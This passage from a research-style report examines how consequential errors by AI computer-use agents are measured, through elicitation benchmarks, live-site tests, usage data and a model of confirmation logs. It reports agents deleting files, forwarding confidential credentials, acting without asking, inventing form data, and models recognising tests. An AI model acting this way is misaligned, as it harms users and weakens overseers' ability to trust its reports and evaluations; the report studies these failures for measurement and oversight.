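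These are elicitation rates, which measure how often a persistent search finds a failure. The base rate, the share of ordinary tasks that go wrong, can be far lower. To make sure that the rewording caused the harm, Jones and colleagues first ran each original task five times and kept only the tasks on which the agent did no harm in any run. So for the same operating system tasks, Haiku's observed rate of harm was zero with the original wording and 72.5% after the search.

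Repeated attempts would raise the rate even if the rewording didn't help. An instruction with a 12% chance of causing harm on each try has about a 72% chance of causing it at least once in ten attempts. The rewording helped too, since 69% to 86% of AutoElicit's successes needed at least one revision of the seed.

The automatic judge also overcounted harmful runs somewhat. People checked a sample of the runs it had labelled harmful and confirmed 79.5% of them. If the same share held for all of Haiku's operating system tasks, its rate on those tasks would fall from 72.5% to about 58%. However, the rates leave out general mistakes such as misclicks, so they understate the total number of errors.

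AutoElicit is more useful for finding which instructions are dangerous. For instance, vague requests to clean something up led agents to delete too much. AutoElicit also tested seven other agents on 117 instructions that people had confirmed as causing harm, running each instruction three times per agent. Depending on the agent, between 35% and 54% of the instructions caused harm at least once, so the weaknesses were not limited to Anthropic's models. A provider could use such instructions to improve its agent, but to estimate how often users run into the problem, it would also have to know how often they write instructions like these.

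### Benchmarks with harmless instructions

Other researchers write fixed sets of tasks in which the instruction is innocent but carrying it out can do harm. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) presents OS-Blind, a set of 300 handmade tasks in 12 categories. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did harm on 73.0% of them. But in 159 of the tasks, the danger comes from things like phishing sites, deceptive pop-ups or illegal content. Most failures on those tasks would count in this report as attacks rather than the agent's own mistakes.

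The other 141 tasks are more relevant. In one, the agent forwards a document containing confidential login details to somebody outside the organisation. Sonnet did harm on 62.4% of these tasks, and the larger Claude 4.5 Opus on 40.4%. Ding and colleagues ran each task three times and counted it as harmful if any run caused harm, so Sonnet could have done harm in anywhere from 21% to 62% of individual runs.

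In *Just Do It!?*, Shayegani, Hines and colleagues (2025) studied blind goal-directedness, their term for a tendency to pursue the user's goal whether or not it is feasible, safe or sensible in context. They wrote 90 tasks and tested nine models. On average, the models showed an intention to do something undesirable in 80.8% of tasks and carried it out in 41.3%. One task was to run a script that would tidy a folder, but the instructions didn't mention that the folder held two scripts. Agents often picked one by its name without reading it, and it deleted every file. The researchers had refined the tasks in pilot runs until the tasks reliably produced this behaviour, so these rates don't apply to ordinary requests.

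Llama 3.2 11B, a small model from Meta, showed bad intentions in 88.8% of tasks but acted on them in only 17.7%, mostly because it wasn't good enough at using a computer. A more capable model with the same judgement would do more damage. Claude Opus 4 showed bad intentions less often, in 63.3% of tasks, but acted on them more often, in 38.9%.

*SEAM* (November 2026) tests agents on everyday hazards, such as allergies and medication interactions, that they can recognise only by combining two individually harmless facts. Its people, sites and mailboxes are all fictitious, so an agent's mistakes can't hurt anyone.

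### Blocking the order on a live website

Simulated sites are safe, but they lack many of the obstacles on real ones, such as login checks and defences against bots. *ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on live websites without letting them place real orders. Its 153 everyday tasks span 144 sites and include shopping, booking appointments and applying for jobs.

First, a person does the task and identifies the final request that would place the order by its address, its type and the data it must contain. When an agent later does the same task, a browser extension and a monitoring program check every request the browser sends. If a request matches, the system saves a copy and blocks the original before it reaches the site. Other requests go through. If the agent ordered running shoes in size 43 instead of 42, the saved request would contain the wrong size, but the shop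 would never receive the order.

The researchers checked whether the system let any harmful requests through. It blocked the final request every time a person did one of the tasks. During the agents' runs, the browser sent 177,687 other requests of kinds that can change a site's records, mostly for tracking and advertising. Of these, 464 contained words such as "submit" or "payment", and the researchers found that none of the 464 did anything irreversible.

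Blocking works only when a single known request causes the harm. The researchers therefore excluded tasks with several irreversible steps in a row, uncontrolled changes to account settings, and payments or subscriptions with no safe stopping point. They also excluded sites that require a government ID or a code sent to a phone. Muse's exchange with the Facebook Marketplace buyer would be hard to test this way, because every message took effect as soon as Muse sent it.

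Eight models took the test. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best, completing 33.3% of the tasks, while GPT-5.4 completed 6.5%, and no model completed 68 of the 153. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, so these scores are already dated, but the reasons for failure are still instructive. Sonnet's score doesn't mean that two-thirds of its orders would have been wrong. The researchers read 26 of its failed runs closely and labelled the problems, sometimes giving a run more than one label:

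| Problem | Times found |
|---|---|
| Blocked by a site's defences against bots | 8 |
| Stopped before submitting | 7 |
| Stuck at login or signup | 5 |
| Chose the wrong version of a product | 4 |
| Repeated actions without progress | 3 |
| Invented information for a form | 2 |

Only six of the 29 labels, those for wrong products and invented information, describe failures that could have become consequential errors. The other 23 are plain task failures, and some are hardly the agent's fault. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) argues more generally that failures on live sites reflect a mix of the agent's limitations and the sites' restrictions.

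Stopping before submission may even be good behaviour, since ClawBench has no user who could approve the order. A cautious agent can therefore fail where one that submits without approval passes. Agents also made worse mistakes when they met obstacles. One replaced a rental application on Zillow with a message on a different property site. Outside a test, a stranger would have received an enquiry the user never wanted to send.

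ClawBench does not report the share of submitted orders that were wrong, which would be the most useful figure here. The blocking system triggered in only 111 of the 1,224 runs. The published success rates imply that the automatic grader passed 215 runs, so at least 104 runs passed without triggering the blocking system. The rules allow this if the agent has done everything required and something else stops it at an acceptable end point. Some of the 111 requests that triggered the system were not real orders. In one run, a shop's checkout page sent a preliminary request with an empty address while the agent was still filling in the form. The researchers have released their recordings, so others could examine all 111 requests, but the sample is small.

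### How tests differ from ordinary use

The main advantage of all these tests is that researchers know the instruction and can examine everything the agent did. But a written instruction doesn't always make clear what the user wanted. One ClawBench task asked for a Big Mac and "one 20 pc McNuggets" from DoorDash. Sonnet added a 20-piece item to the cart, and the grader counted this against it because the person who did the task first had ordered two 10-piece items. Many customers would have been happy with Sonnet's choice. In another run, the grader passed a form for the Make-A-Wish charity although it contained a phone number the agent had invented.

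One run of each task also isn't enough to show how an agent will behave next time. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) had an agent using GPT-5 attempt each OSWorld task ten times. It solved about 78% of the tasks at least once, but only about 36% every time. In a separate experiment with three attempts per task, Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues rewrote the instructions to spell out what counted as success. The share of tasks that GPT-5 solved all three times rose from 45.4% to 57.6%. Real users rarely write such careful instructions, so tests that use them may overstate agents' reliability.

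Agents may also behave differently when they recognise a test. In OpenAI's simulation of coding work, Astra's reasoning showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original sessions with other models. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception, found such signs in 41.1% of samples at one setting. Because of this and the limited time for testing, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about the model either way.

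Most of these tests also have no real user. A person watching the screen might stop an error that a test would count, or might approve one that a careful researcher would have caught. The tests don't measure either of these opposing effects.

Controlled tests also don't show what happens after an error. OpenAI judged that a user could reverse eight of Operator's 13 errors within minutes, but no customer had to persuade a shop to accept a return. ClawBench blocks the request before it reaches the site, so nobody learns whether the site would have accepted it. Sonnet's DoorDash request lacked the cart number that DoorDash requires, so the customer would probably have received no food, even though Sonnet had concluded that both items were correct.

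## Usage data from deployed agents

Companies that provide agents can observe what people ask the agents to do in ordinary use, and a few have published studies of these requests since late 2025. The studies cover far more activity than any controlled test, and most of the tasks are ones that users wanted done. But the studies mostly count requests and actions without checking whether each action was right.

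### What usage studies count

Usage data may count users, requests, sessions, individual actions or software downloads. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) examines adoption of OpenAI's Codex, a platform for coding and other work, along with the tasks people give it and how heavily they use it. Automated classifiers categorize the activity, so the researchers don't read users' messages.

Sorting tasks into broad categories protects privacy, but it can remove the details that would reveal an error. If a classifier turns "order running shoes in size 42" into "shopping for goods", nobody can tell from the category that the agent ordered size 43.

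Some studies also measure quality. Yang, Zyskowski and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Agents Reshape Knowledge Work*, compared Perplexity's search product with Computer, its agent for whole tasks. Computer worked on its own for 26 minutes per session, compared with 33 seconds for search, and its rate of user dissatisfaction per query was 55% lower. Dissatisfaction is a weak measure of wrong actions, though, because users may be satisfied when they haven't noticed that a hotel booking has the wrong date, or dissatisfied when the agent sensibly refuses to guess a passport number.

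### Anthropic's sample of a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) comes closer to measuring actions that could do harm. Many developers build agents on Anthropic's Claude models through its public API. To run code or send an email, the model issues a tool call, an instruction that the developer's software carries out. Anthropic randomly sampled 998,481 of these tool calls from late 2025 and early 2026 and had Claude classify them.

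Only 0.8% of the calls appeared to be irreversible actions, such as sending an email to a customer. In 73% of calls, a human appeared to be in the loop in some way. In 80%, the agent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required human approval.

All three figures depend on Claude's judgement. When Anthropic checked some of the labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but it sometimes reported a human where there was none. For instance, a transcript can contain a person's message that the agent is only moderating. Anthropic therefore calls its estimates of human involvement an upper bound. However, some customers may review an agent's work in their own systems, where Anthropic can't see it.

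Humans were involved in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, like editing a line of code, and 67% on highly complex ones, though they didn't necessarily approve each action. Anthropic suggests that approving every step becomes less practical as the number of steps grows, and that complex tasks may come more often from experienced users. In its own coding agent, experienced users approve fewer actions individually but interrupt more.

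The sample also mixes real actions with simulated ones. Anthropic couldn't tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered took place, and it believes many apparent data thefts were security tests. If a developer tests an agent by having it email imaginary customers, those emails may count as irreversible even though nobody receives them.

Nearly half of the calls came from software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent. The average rate of irreversible calls is therefore weak evidence about agents that shop or book travel. If none of the software calls were irreversible, the rate among the remaining calls would be about 1.6%. The rate could be much higher for an agent that mainly sends messages.

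### Exposure and error

In the sample, 0.8% corresponds to about 8,000 calls. The percentage measures exposure, meaning how often agents appeared to take irreversible actions, but it doesn't measure how many of those actions were wrong. If all 8,000 calls sent emails to customers, the figure would be 0.8% whether every email was correct or 800 of them went to the wrong person.

If Claude's labels are right, at most 0.8% of the calls are irreversible mistakes, but the share of consequential errors could exceed 0.8% because some of them are reversible. For example, Claude might label an order for the wrong shoes reversible because the shop accepts returns, but the order would still be a consequential error.

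These percentages also don't show how many irreversible actions went ahead without human involvement. About 270,000 calls had no apparent human in the loop, and they could include all 8,000 irreversible calls or none. If human involvement were unrelated to reversibility, the overlap would be about 2,200 calls. The real number may be lower, since developers have good reason to require approval for the actions that are hardest to undo.

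Anthropic says that privacy constraints prevent it from manually inspecting the data behind the 8,000 calls, which would be an obvious place to start an audit. It also has no reliable way to link separate API requests into sessions. A website's reply normally reaches the model in the next request, so a classifier given a single call has a record of what the agent tried to do but not of the result. Muse's duplicate hotel booking in Santa Monica would have looked like two ordinary bookings.

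### Why the share of tasks is probably higher

A task usually takes many tool calls, and often only the last one is irreversible. Suppose an agent makes 50 calls each time it books a restaurant table. It searches, reads reviews, checks times and fills in a form, then uses the last call to submit the booking. Only 2% of its calls change anything at the restaurant, even though every task ends with a booking.

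The share of tasks with an irreversible call equals the share of calls that are irreversible, multiplied by the average number of calls per task and divided by the average number of irreversible calls in the tasks that have any. If each of those tasks had one irreversible call, 0.8% of calls would mean 8% of tasks if the average task took 10 calls, and 40% if it took 50. Anthropic can't make this conversion for its API sample because it sees each call separately.

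Long tasks usually make the share of calls that are irreversible understate the share of tasks that include an irreversible step. A coding session with 1,000 file edits adds as many calls to the sample as 20 restaurant bookings with 50 calls each, but may contain no irreversible step. The share of calls could overstate the share of tasks in unusual cases, such as when a few very long tasks each send thousands of emails. One call can also contain several actions if the agent writes scripts.

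### What people ask Comet to do

Perplexity's data on its Comet browser come closer to a count of tasks. *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) classifies requests from a random sample of 100,000 people who had used Comet's agent between July and October 2025. These were requests for the agent to control the browser or act in a connected application such as email.

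Perplexity advertises Comet for chores like managing inboxes and ordering groceries, according to the AI Agent Index, an academic catalogue of agents. In practice, the most common single task was help with course exercises, at 9.4% of requests, followed by summarising research and editing documents. Shopping accounted for 10% of requests, but most of these involved searching for or comparing products. The table shows how often users requested some of the tasks that change something outside the session.

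| Task | Share of agent requests (%) |
|---|---|
| Manage account settings or profiles | 4.33 |
| Complete job applications | 2.31 |
| Engage with social media posts | 1.96 |
| Delete emails or unsubscribe | 1.75 |
| Send social media or text messages | 1.39 |
| Send professional connection requests or messages | 1.12 |
| Send emails | 0.55 |
| Book flights or other transport | 0.26 |
| Buy services | 0.21 |
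| Buy or sell stocks | 0.18 |
| Book lodging | 0.10 |
| Book restaurants | 0.09 |

These shares add up to about 14% of requests, though a request that includes two of the tasks counts twice. Yang and colleagues reported only tasks that appeared in more than 5% of the requests in each category. Purchases of goods fell below that threshold, so they made up less than about 0.45% of all requests.

Many case reports describe wrong purchases, but Comet users asked for job applications about nine times as often as flight bookings. If an agent invents a qualification and the employer rejects the application without giving a reason, the applicant may never learn about the error.

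The table shows what users wanted the agent to do, whether or not it succeeded. Its smallest figures are the least certain. Yang and colleagues' classifier matched the task labels on 81% of 1,000 reference queries, so a few mislabelled hotel searches could noticeably inflate the count of hotel bookings. They also left out business users and a small number of requests that triggered more than one call to the browser or a connected application. Some of those requests may have been complicated tasks, such as finding an invoice in an inbox and then paying it on a website.

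Early users heavily influenced the results. The first group to get Comet made up 4.3% of its users but made 18.9% of agent requests. On average, they made nine times as many requests as people who joined after Comet opened to everyone. Two products with the same number of users can therefore have very different numbers of agent requests, and so of opportunities for error. Yang and colleagues left the study of the agent's common failure modes for future work.

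### Tools that let agents act

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) studies software that developers share publicly, so it doesn't need providers' logs. Many agents get their tools from packages called servers, which use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to other software. Stein, a researcher at the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford, collected 177,436 of these tools, published between November 2024 and February 2026, and estimated their popularity from downloads.

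Over that period, tools that change something, for instance by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. The number of servers with payment tools grew from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

Downloads don't show how often agents use a tool. A developer may install a payment tool and never use it, or install it once and let an agent make thousands of payments. Stein had download data for only 3,854 of the 19,388 servers and had to assume that each installation meant one use of every tool on the server. Software development and other IT tools accounted for 90% of server downloads.

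The method works worst for computer-use agents because their tools are general-purpose. A tool for transferring cryptocurrency has an obvious purpose, but a browser tool's click function can open a menu or buy a plane ticket. Stein could count downloads of general-purpose tools, which grew from 41% to 50% of all downloads, but couldn't classify what agents did with them.

### How many people use Muse

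Meta's chief executive told analysts on 21 October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up Muse since its launch on 8 September, and that a quarter of them used it daily (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). He said that shopping was the most common use and that the average purchase was over $200.

The Information's *Meta’s Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal data showing that, a few weeks after the launch, more than 3 million people gave Muse at least one prompt each week and more than 4 million used it in some way.

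None of these figures gives the number of purchases. If 2.5 million people, a quarter of those who had set up Muse, each bought something through it once a month, an error rate of one in 1,000 would produce 2,500 wrong orders a month. A rate of one in 100 would produce 25,000. The user figures are equally consistent with either rate. Meta plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse helps complete a sale, according to Osmonbekov, so it will need to count those sales. If Meta published that count, outsiders would have a denominator for the error rate on purchases, but not on messages or forms.

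### What providers disclose about monitoring

Users and researchers also need records of what the agents did. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed public information on 30 prominent agents up to the end of 2025. Ten agents provided detailed traces of their actions with visible reasoning, and six showed only summaries of their reasoning, without detailed traces. Twelve offered no usage monitoring or only told users when they had reached a usage limit. A user of one of those twelve who finds an unexpected charge may have no list of the agent's actions to check.

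The providers may still keep full logs internally. Staufer and colleagues relied on public documents and demonstrations and did not test the agents' behaviour. They asked the companies to correct the entries on their agents but received substantive comments on only four of the 30 entries. For 25 agents, they found no published results from internal safety tests.

Perplexity has disclosed much more about how people use Comet than about the errors it makes. The company supplied data on hundreds of millions of interactions for the usage study, but Staufer and colleagues found no safety evaluation specific to Comet and no testing by outsiders. They also report that Comet lacks the approval steps that ChatGPT agent has for sensitive actions, so its purchases could be absent from a log of confirmations.

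Websites often get no clear sign that an agent is visiting. For 21 of the 30 agents, Staufer and colleagues found no documentation of the agent identifying itself as AI by default. Seven had published stable identifiers and network addresses that websites could use to recognise them, while six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. A shop trying to count orders from agents would therefore miss some.

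## What a confirmation log can and cannot reveal

Unlike most usage data, a confirmation log records users' judgements of whether an action was right, because each entry contains a user's answer to a specific proposal. The number of rejections depends on how often the agent makes errors, but also on how often it asks and how carefully users check. An agent provider can't separate these causes using the log alone, so the number of rejections isn't a reliable measure of its agent's errors.

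### What one entry contains

Suppose an agent is about to order running shoes in size 43, but the user wanted 42. It asks for approval, the user agrees after four seconds, and the agent clicks "Place order". A full record of this exchange would have six fields. Providers have published little about the format of their logs, but OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page for the successor to Operator, describes some of that product's records.

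| Field | In this example | Does OpenAI keep it? |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | Order one pair of shoes, size 43, for 90 euros | Unknown as a separate field |
| Wording shown | "I'm ready to order the running shoes for 90 euros. Should I go ahead?" | Yes, if the request appears in the chat |
| Page state | The shop's checkout page | Keeps screenshots, but unknown whether there is one for every prompt |
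| Answer | Approved | Yes, if the user answers in the chat |
| Time taken | Four seconds | Unknown |
| Agent's next step | Click on "Place order" | Keeps browsing history and screenshots, but unknown for single clicks |

The proposed action and the page state matter because the wording of a confirmation request can omit the detail that would reveal a mistake. In one of OpenAI's published examples for Operator, the agent tells the user that it has selected all the emails under a certain label and is about to delete them, without saying how many there are. The screenshot shows two selected emails, but the same wording would fit 2,000, and an auditor who had only the text couldn't tell how many deletions the user had approved.

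OpenAI keeps ChatGPT agent's chats, browsing histories and screenshots until the user deletes them, and then removes them within 90 days. A log studied a year later would be missing whatever users had deleted, which might well include their most private tasks. The agent also takes no screenshots while the user controls the browser, so if the user takes over to fill in a payment page, there is no picture of what they typed. Companies that use the agent can export less than OpenAI holds, because their compliance records include the conversations but not the agent's individual actions.

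Staff may read a record only for certain purposes. OpenAI lists four: investigating abuse or security incidents, answering support requests, handling legal matters and improving its models. A study of error rates would fit best under improving its models, but users can opt out of that use.

OpenAI has since withdrawn ChatGPT agent and directs users to ChatGPT Work, whose browser runs on a remote computer. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, the new agent asks for confirmation in the chat, so the chat probably also keeps the wording of each request and the user's answer. For other data, OpenAI refers users to their general data settings and doesn't specify what happens to screenshots.

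Other products keep different records. Users of Anthropic's browser extension can look up their permission history, though Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide* doesn't list its fields. In ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November 2026 so that its dots agents could pay for things, the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a fingerprint or face scan (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be 'safe and easy to use'*). Each approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy. It's unclear whether a refusal creates one too, and without records of refusals nobody could calculate even a rejection rate.

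OpenAI's coding agent seems to have the most complete log. Quantum Zeitgeist's *OpenAI’s Auto-Review Mode Cuts Interruptions For Low-Risk Codex Actions* reports that the agent's exported records include users' prompts, decisions on whether to approve a tool, and network activity. Similar records from a browser agent would make it much easier to connect an approval with what happened next.

Response times would be useful if providers kept them, though fast answers are more informative than slow ones. Someone who approves a long grocery order in two seconds can't have read it. But the cloud browser keeps working after the user has closed the computer and pauses when it needs confirmation, so an answer that arrives three hours later probably means the user was at lunch or asleep.

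### Four questions about each action

The log's contents depend on whether the action needed a prompt, whether the agent showed one, whether the prompt described the action correctly, and whether the user approved.

| Needed? | Shown? | Correct description? | Approved? | What the log contains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | An approval, even if the user overlooked a mistake |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | No | A rejection, because of a mistake or a change of mind |
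| Yes | Yes | No | Yes | An approval of something the agent did not do |
| Yes | Yes | No | No | A rejection, perhaps of an action that was right |
| Yes | No | – | – | Nothing |
| No | Yes | Yes or no | Yes or no | An entry that may look like any other |
| No | No | – | – | Nothing, as intended |

None of the four answers shows whether the action was right, so approved orders for size 43 and size 42 belong in the same row.

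Some entries don't fit neatly into any row. A user may reply "yes, but in 42", which both approves the purchase and corrects a mistake. Or the user may not reply at all. According to the AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT Agent* entry, that agent could sometimes go ahead without the feedback it had asked for. A log that allowed only "approved" and "rejected" would have to record the missing reply as one or the other.

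### A model of rejections and errors

A simple model shows how much remains unknown after counting rejections. Let N be the number of actions that need confirmation and e the share of them that are wrong. The agent asks for confirmation before a share r of these actions (its confirmation recall). When asked, users reject a share d of the wrong actions (the detection rate) and a share f of the correct ones.

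The agent then shows N·r prompts. Of these, N·r·e are for wrong actions, and users reject a share d of them. The other N·r·(1−e) are for correct actions, and users reject a share f. Adding the two gives the rejections in the log:

logged rejections = N·r·(e·d + (1−e)·f)

There are N·e wrong actions in total, and the prompts stop N·e·r·d of them. The rest take effect:

realised errors = N·e·(1−r·d)

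Suppose that N is 10,000, recall is 92% (close to what OpenAI measured for Operator), and users never reject a correct action. The agent shows 9,200 prompts, and the log contains 230 rejections. This log could result if 5% of the actions are wrong and users catch half of the wrong ones they see, which leaves 270 realised errors. It could also result if about 2.8% of the actions are wrong and users catch 90% of the wrong ones they see, which leaves only about 48.

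Many other combinations also fit:

| Detection rate | Error rate that fits 230 rejections | Wrong actions | Realised errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.5% | 250 | 20 |
| 90% | 2.8% | 278 | 48 |
| 50% | 5% | 500 | 270 |
| 25% | 10% | 1,000 | 770 |
| 10% | 25% | 2,500 | 2,270 |

In every row, the realised errors are the wrong actions minus the 230 that users stopped. The log records those 230 but not the total number of wrong actions. The total must be at least 230, but the log sets no useful maximum.

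Once users reject some correct actions, the number of rejections no longer gives even a minimum for the number of errors. People change their minds, find the delivery too slow or decide that the shoes cost too much. If the error rate is 5%, the detection rate is 50% and users also reject 2% of correct actions, the log gains about 175 rejections, for a total of about 405. Unless users explain their reasons, these look the same as the 230 rejections of actual mistakes. A provider that counted all 405 as caught mistakes would overstate its users' catches by three-quarters, while the number of realised errors stayed at 270. An agent that never made a mistake would still produce 230 rejections if users turned down 2.5% of its proposals.

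The model uses the same recall for right and wrong actions, although recall may well be lower for wrong ones. With an error rate of 5%, an agent that asks before only 60% of wrong actions but almost 94% of correct ones still has an overall recall of 92%. If the detection rate is 50% and no correct actions are rejected, the log would contain 150 rejections instead of 230, which would make the agent look better, but there would be 350 realised errors instead of 270.

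N is uncertain too. The provider can count the 9,200 prompts in its log, but the log omits the 800 actions the agent took without asking. The provider could estimate N by dividing the number of prompts by the recall measured in a laboratory test, if the agent asks as reliably in ordinary use as it did in the test.

### OpenAI's 90% figure

The model also helps interpret OpenAI's claim that confirmations cut the risk from Operator's mistakes by about 90%. Without prompts, all N·e errors would take effect, so prompts reduce the count by the share r·d. If r is 0.92, a 90% reduction requires d to be about 0.98, which means users would have to catch 98 of every 100 wrong actions the agent showed them. With OpenAI's later recall estimate of 90.8% for Operator, they would have to catch 99.

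OpenAI hasn't explained the calculation, so "risk" could also mean expected harm rather than the number of errors. For example, an agent might be about to make ten wrong purchases, one for 1,000 euros and nine for 10 euros each. If it asks about all ten and the user stops only the expensive one, the number of errors falls by 10%, but the money lost falls by about 92%. Users could then be careless about small purchases and still avoid most of the harm.

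Or OpenAI may have counted a mistake as prevented whenever the agent asked about it. That would give a reduction of 92%, which rounds to "approximately 90%", even if OpenAI never measured users' behaviour. This is a guess, but it doesn't depend on unpublished data about how well people check. If it's correct, the 90% is an upper limit that assumes users catch every mistake the agent asks about.

### Standing permissions

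A standing permission is a user's approval of actions the agent hasn't yet proposed. It spares the user repeated prompts, but the confirmation log then lacks the entries those prompts would have created.

OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* says that, for apps connected to a ChatGPT account, such as email, ChatGPT can be set to ask before everything, ask only before making changes, approve low-risk actions by itself or, for some apps, carry out every supported action without asking. Users can also grant standing permission from a prompt, which may offer "Always allow" or a button that approves the current action and future low-risk ones, in addition to "Allow once" and "Deny". A single click can therefore replace hundreds of later log entries. ChatGPT may also block a sensitive action without showing a prompt, so a wrong action can be stopped without any user having rejected it.

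Anthropic's extension has three modes. In manual mode, Claude asks before each action, though users of the older side panel can approve a whole plan at the start. In automatic mode, the default in the newer panel, Claude checks its own actions for safety and asks only when it sees a need. In the third mode, Claude skips approvals, and nothing checks its actions automatically. Users can also allow all actions on a particular website, but Anthropic warns that Claude may then do things they didn't intend. Some steps, such as entering sensitive information, still need explicit permission.

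Automatic mode also changes which actions reach the log. If the safety check keeps blocking Claude's actions, Claude goes back to asking before each step. Prompts then come disproportionately from sessions that were already going badly, so the share that users reject would be a poor guide to the smooth sessions.

OpenAI's dots follow the same trend. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) explains that users define what a dot may do on its own and can set Custom Rules for it. ChatGPT Wallet still asks for approval before every purchase, but Constantin reports that OpenAI expects users eventually to hand purchases over entirely, within limits on spending, categories or time. A 100-euro limit on shoes would stop an agent from buying a more expensive pair, but not from buying the wrong size.

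Consider the model's case with 10,000 actions, a 5% error rate, a 50% detection rate and no rejections of correct actions. Suppose users now grant standing permission for half of the actions and the agent's accuracy doesn't change. The log shrinks to 4,600 prompts with 115 rejections. Realised errors rise from 270 to 385, because all 250 wrong actions in the unprompted half take effect. Yet users still reject 2.5% of the prompts they see. The provider could also report unchanged recall, since actions the user has already approved no longer need confirmation.

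Some broad permissions don't have this effect. In the cloud browser, OpenAI separates access to a website from approval of the agent's actions there, so a user who always allows a travel site should still get a prompt before a booking. Two "always allow" settings can therefore produce very different logs.

In coding agents, software has begun to answer confirmation requests. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) describes a second agent that approves or denies risky actions in place of the user. Computer use is partly excluded, according to OpenAI's developer documentation, because requests to let the agent operate an app still go to the user. If that changes, a log will need to record whether the user or a model answered each request, because a reviewing model's detection rate can't be used as a person's.

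### Other errors that leave no rejection

Even without standing permissions, an agent can act when it should have asked, as Operator did when it bought Geoffrey Fowler's eggs. Finding such cases requires a record of everything the agent did. OpenAI has one such source for GPT-6 Astra, because it automatically monitors all use of the model with tools by people outside the company. But OpenAI built that system to detect misaligned behaviour, so it may not flag an accidental mix-up between two shoe sizes.

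Harm can also happen before the agent asks for confirmation. For example, an agent booking a clinic appointment might type the user's diagnosis into a form that sends data to the clinic's server as it is typed. When the agent asks whether to submit the form, the user, who never meant to mention the diagnosis, says no. The log contains a rejection, which looks like a mistake caught in time, and the error counts as stopped in the model, even though the clinic already has the diagnosis.

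Even a careful user can approve the wrong action if the prompt is inaccurate. The agent usually describes an action from its own reading of the page, so if it misreads size 43 as 42, it will ask for approval to order size 42, and a user who wants a 42 has no reason to refuse. If Operator had asked Fowler before buying his groceries, it might well have quoted the same wrong total that it reported afterwards. An auditor might find such a mismatch by checking the screenshot, but only if the screenshot shows the relevant part of the page.

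After approval, the outcome depends on the agent's next actions and on the website. The agent may place the order twice, the price may change between the prompt and the click, or the shop may later cancel the order. Muse's double booking in Santa Monica could have followed a single approval, and a log that ended with the user's answer would look the same whether Muse booked one room or two.

Users stop some mistakes without answering a prompt. On sensitive sites such as email services, Operator's watch mode paused the agent whenever the user became inactive or left the page. A user who was watching could interrupt the agent as soon as it opened the wrong message. This catches the mistake before any prompt appears, so it is not counted as a rejection. Fowler caught Operator's misreading of his internet bill in much the same way.

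The cloud browser sometimes hands the last step to the user, who may then submit a form containing an error the agent made earlier. The shop receives the wrong order, and the log contains no approval for it.

### What the log is good for

A confirmation log shows what agents try to do much better than it shows how often they make errors. If it contains 6,000 prompts for purchases, 3,000 for messages and 200 for deletions, the provider knows roughly where its agent could do damage. Few outsiders have these counts, which provide some of the exposure data missing from case reports and user numbers.

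The number of prompts in a log can differ from the number of actions. A user who rejects size 43 and then approves size 42 has answered two prompts but made one purchase, while an agent that asks once for permission to send ten emails creates one entry for ten actions. In OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT agent, recall was highest for critical actions such as purchases, so a count of purchase prompts should need less correction than a count of prompts for minor changes. Actions under standing permissions need a separate count.

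Rejections are also useful because they record near misses, errors that a user stopped in time. The best entries include a reason, such as "No, I asked for 42". An engineer can combine that reply with the instruction and the screenshot to identify the mistake, the page that caused it and the correct answer. The provider can then fix the fault and add the task to its tests without knowing the overall error rate.

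The errors that users catch at confirmation prompts aren't a fair sample of all errors, because people can spot a wrong price or date in a short prompt more easily than an invented answer on the third page of a form. A provider that set its priorities by the number of rejections would work hardest on the mistakes that users already catch.

Trends over time can be informative if the product stays the same. Suppose users normally reject 2% of flight bookings, and one day the rate for a single airline jumps to 10% while the rates for other airlines don't change. The airline has probably redesigned its page or changed its fares in a way that confuses the agent. The provider can check by looking at that day's rejections.

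Comparisons across versions are much weaker, because an update can change what the agent is allowed to do. The July 2026 version of OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT* told users to keep to public websites that didn't require a login or payment. The following month, OpenAI let the browser work on sites where users sign in, Notebookcheck reported. The current instructions mention confirmations for bookings and payments. A log from July would consist largely of actions such as requesting quotes, while one from November could include paying hotel bills. A change in the rejection rate between them might come entirely from the new tasks.

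Differences between companies are even larger. Anthropic prohibits Claude in Chrome from making purchases in any mode, whereas OpenAI built ChatGPT Wallet for them. In manual mode, Claude also asks before ordinary steps that OpenAI's cloud browser would take without a prompt. If users rejected 1% of one company's prompts and 3% of the other's, a reader could conclude almost nothing about which agent made more mistakes.

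### Why a rejection rate might fall

Suppose that in January an agent shows 9,200 prompts and users reject about 405, or 4.4%. As in the earlier example, the error rate is 5%, the detection rate is 50% and users reject 2% of correct actions. In June the agent shows the same number of prompts, but users reject only 230, or 2.5%. The provider hasn't changed the permissions or the rules for when the agent asks for confirmation.

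When users reject fewer of the agent's proposals, the agent may have improved. Users may also have stopped reading the prompts closely, or they may have become better at telling the agent what they want, so that they turn down fewer correct proposals. Any one of these changes could explain the whole drop.

| What changed | January | June | Realised errors in June |
|---|---|---|---|
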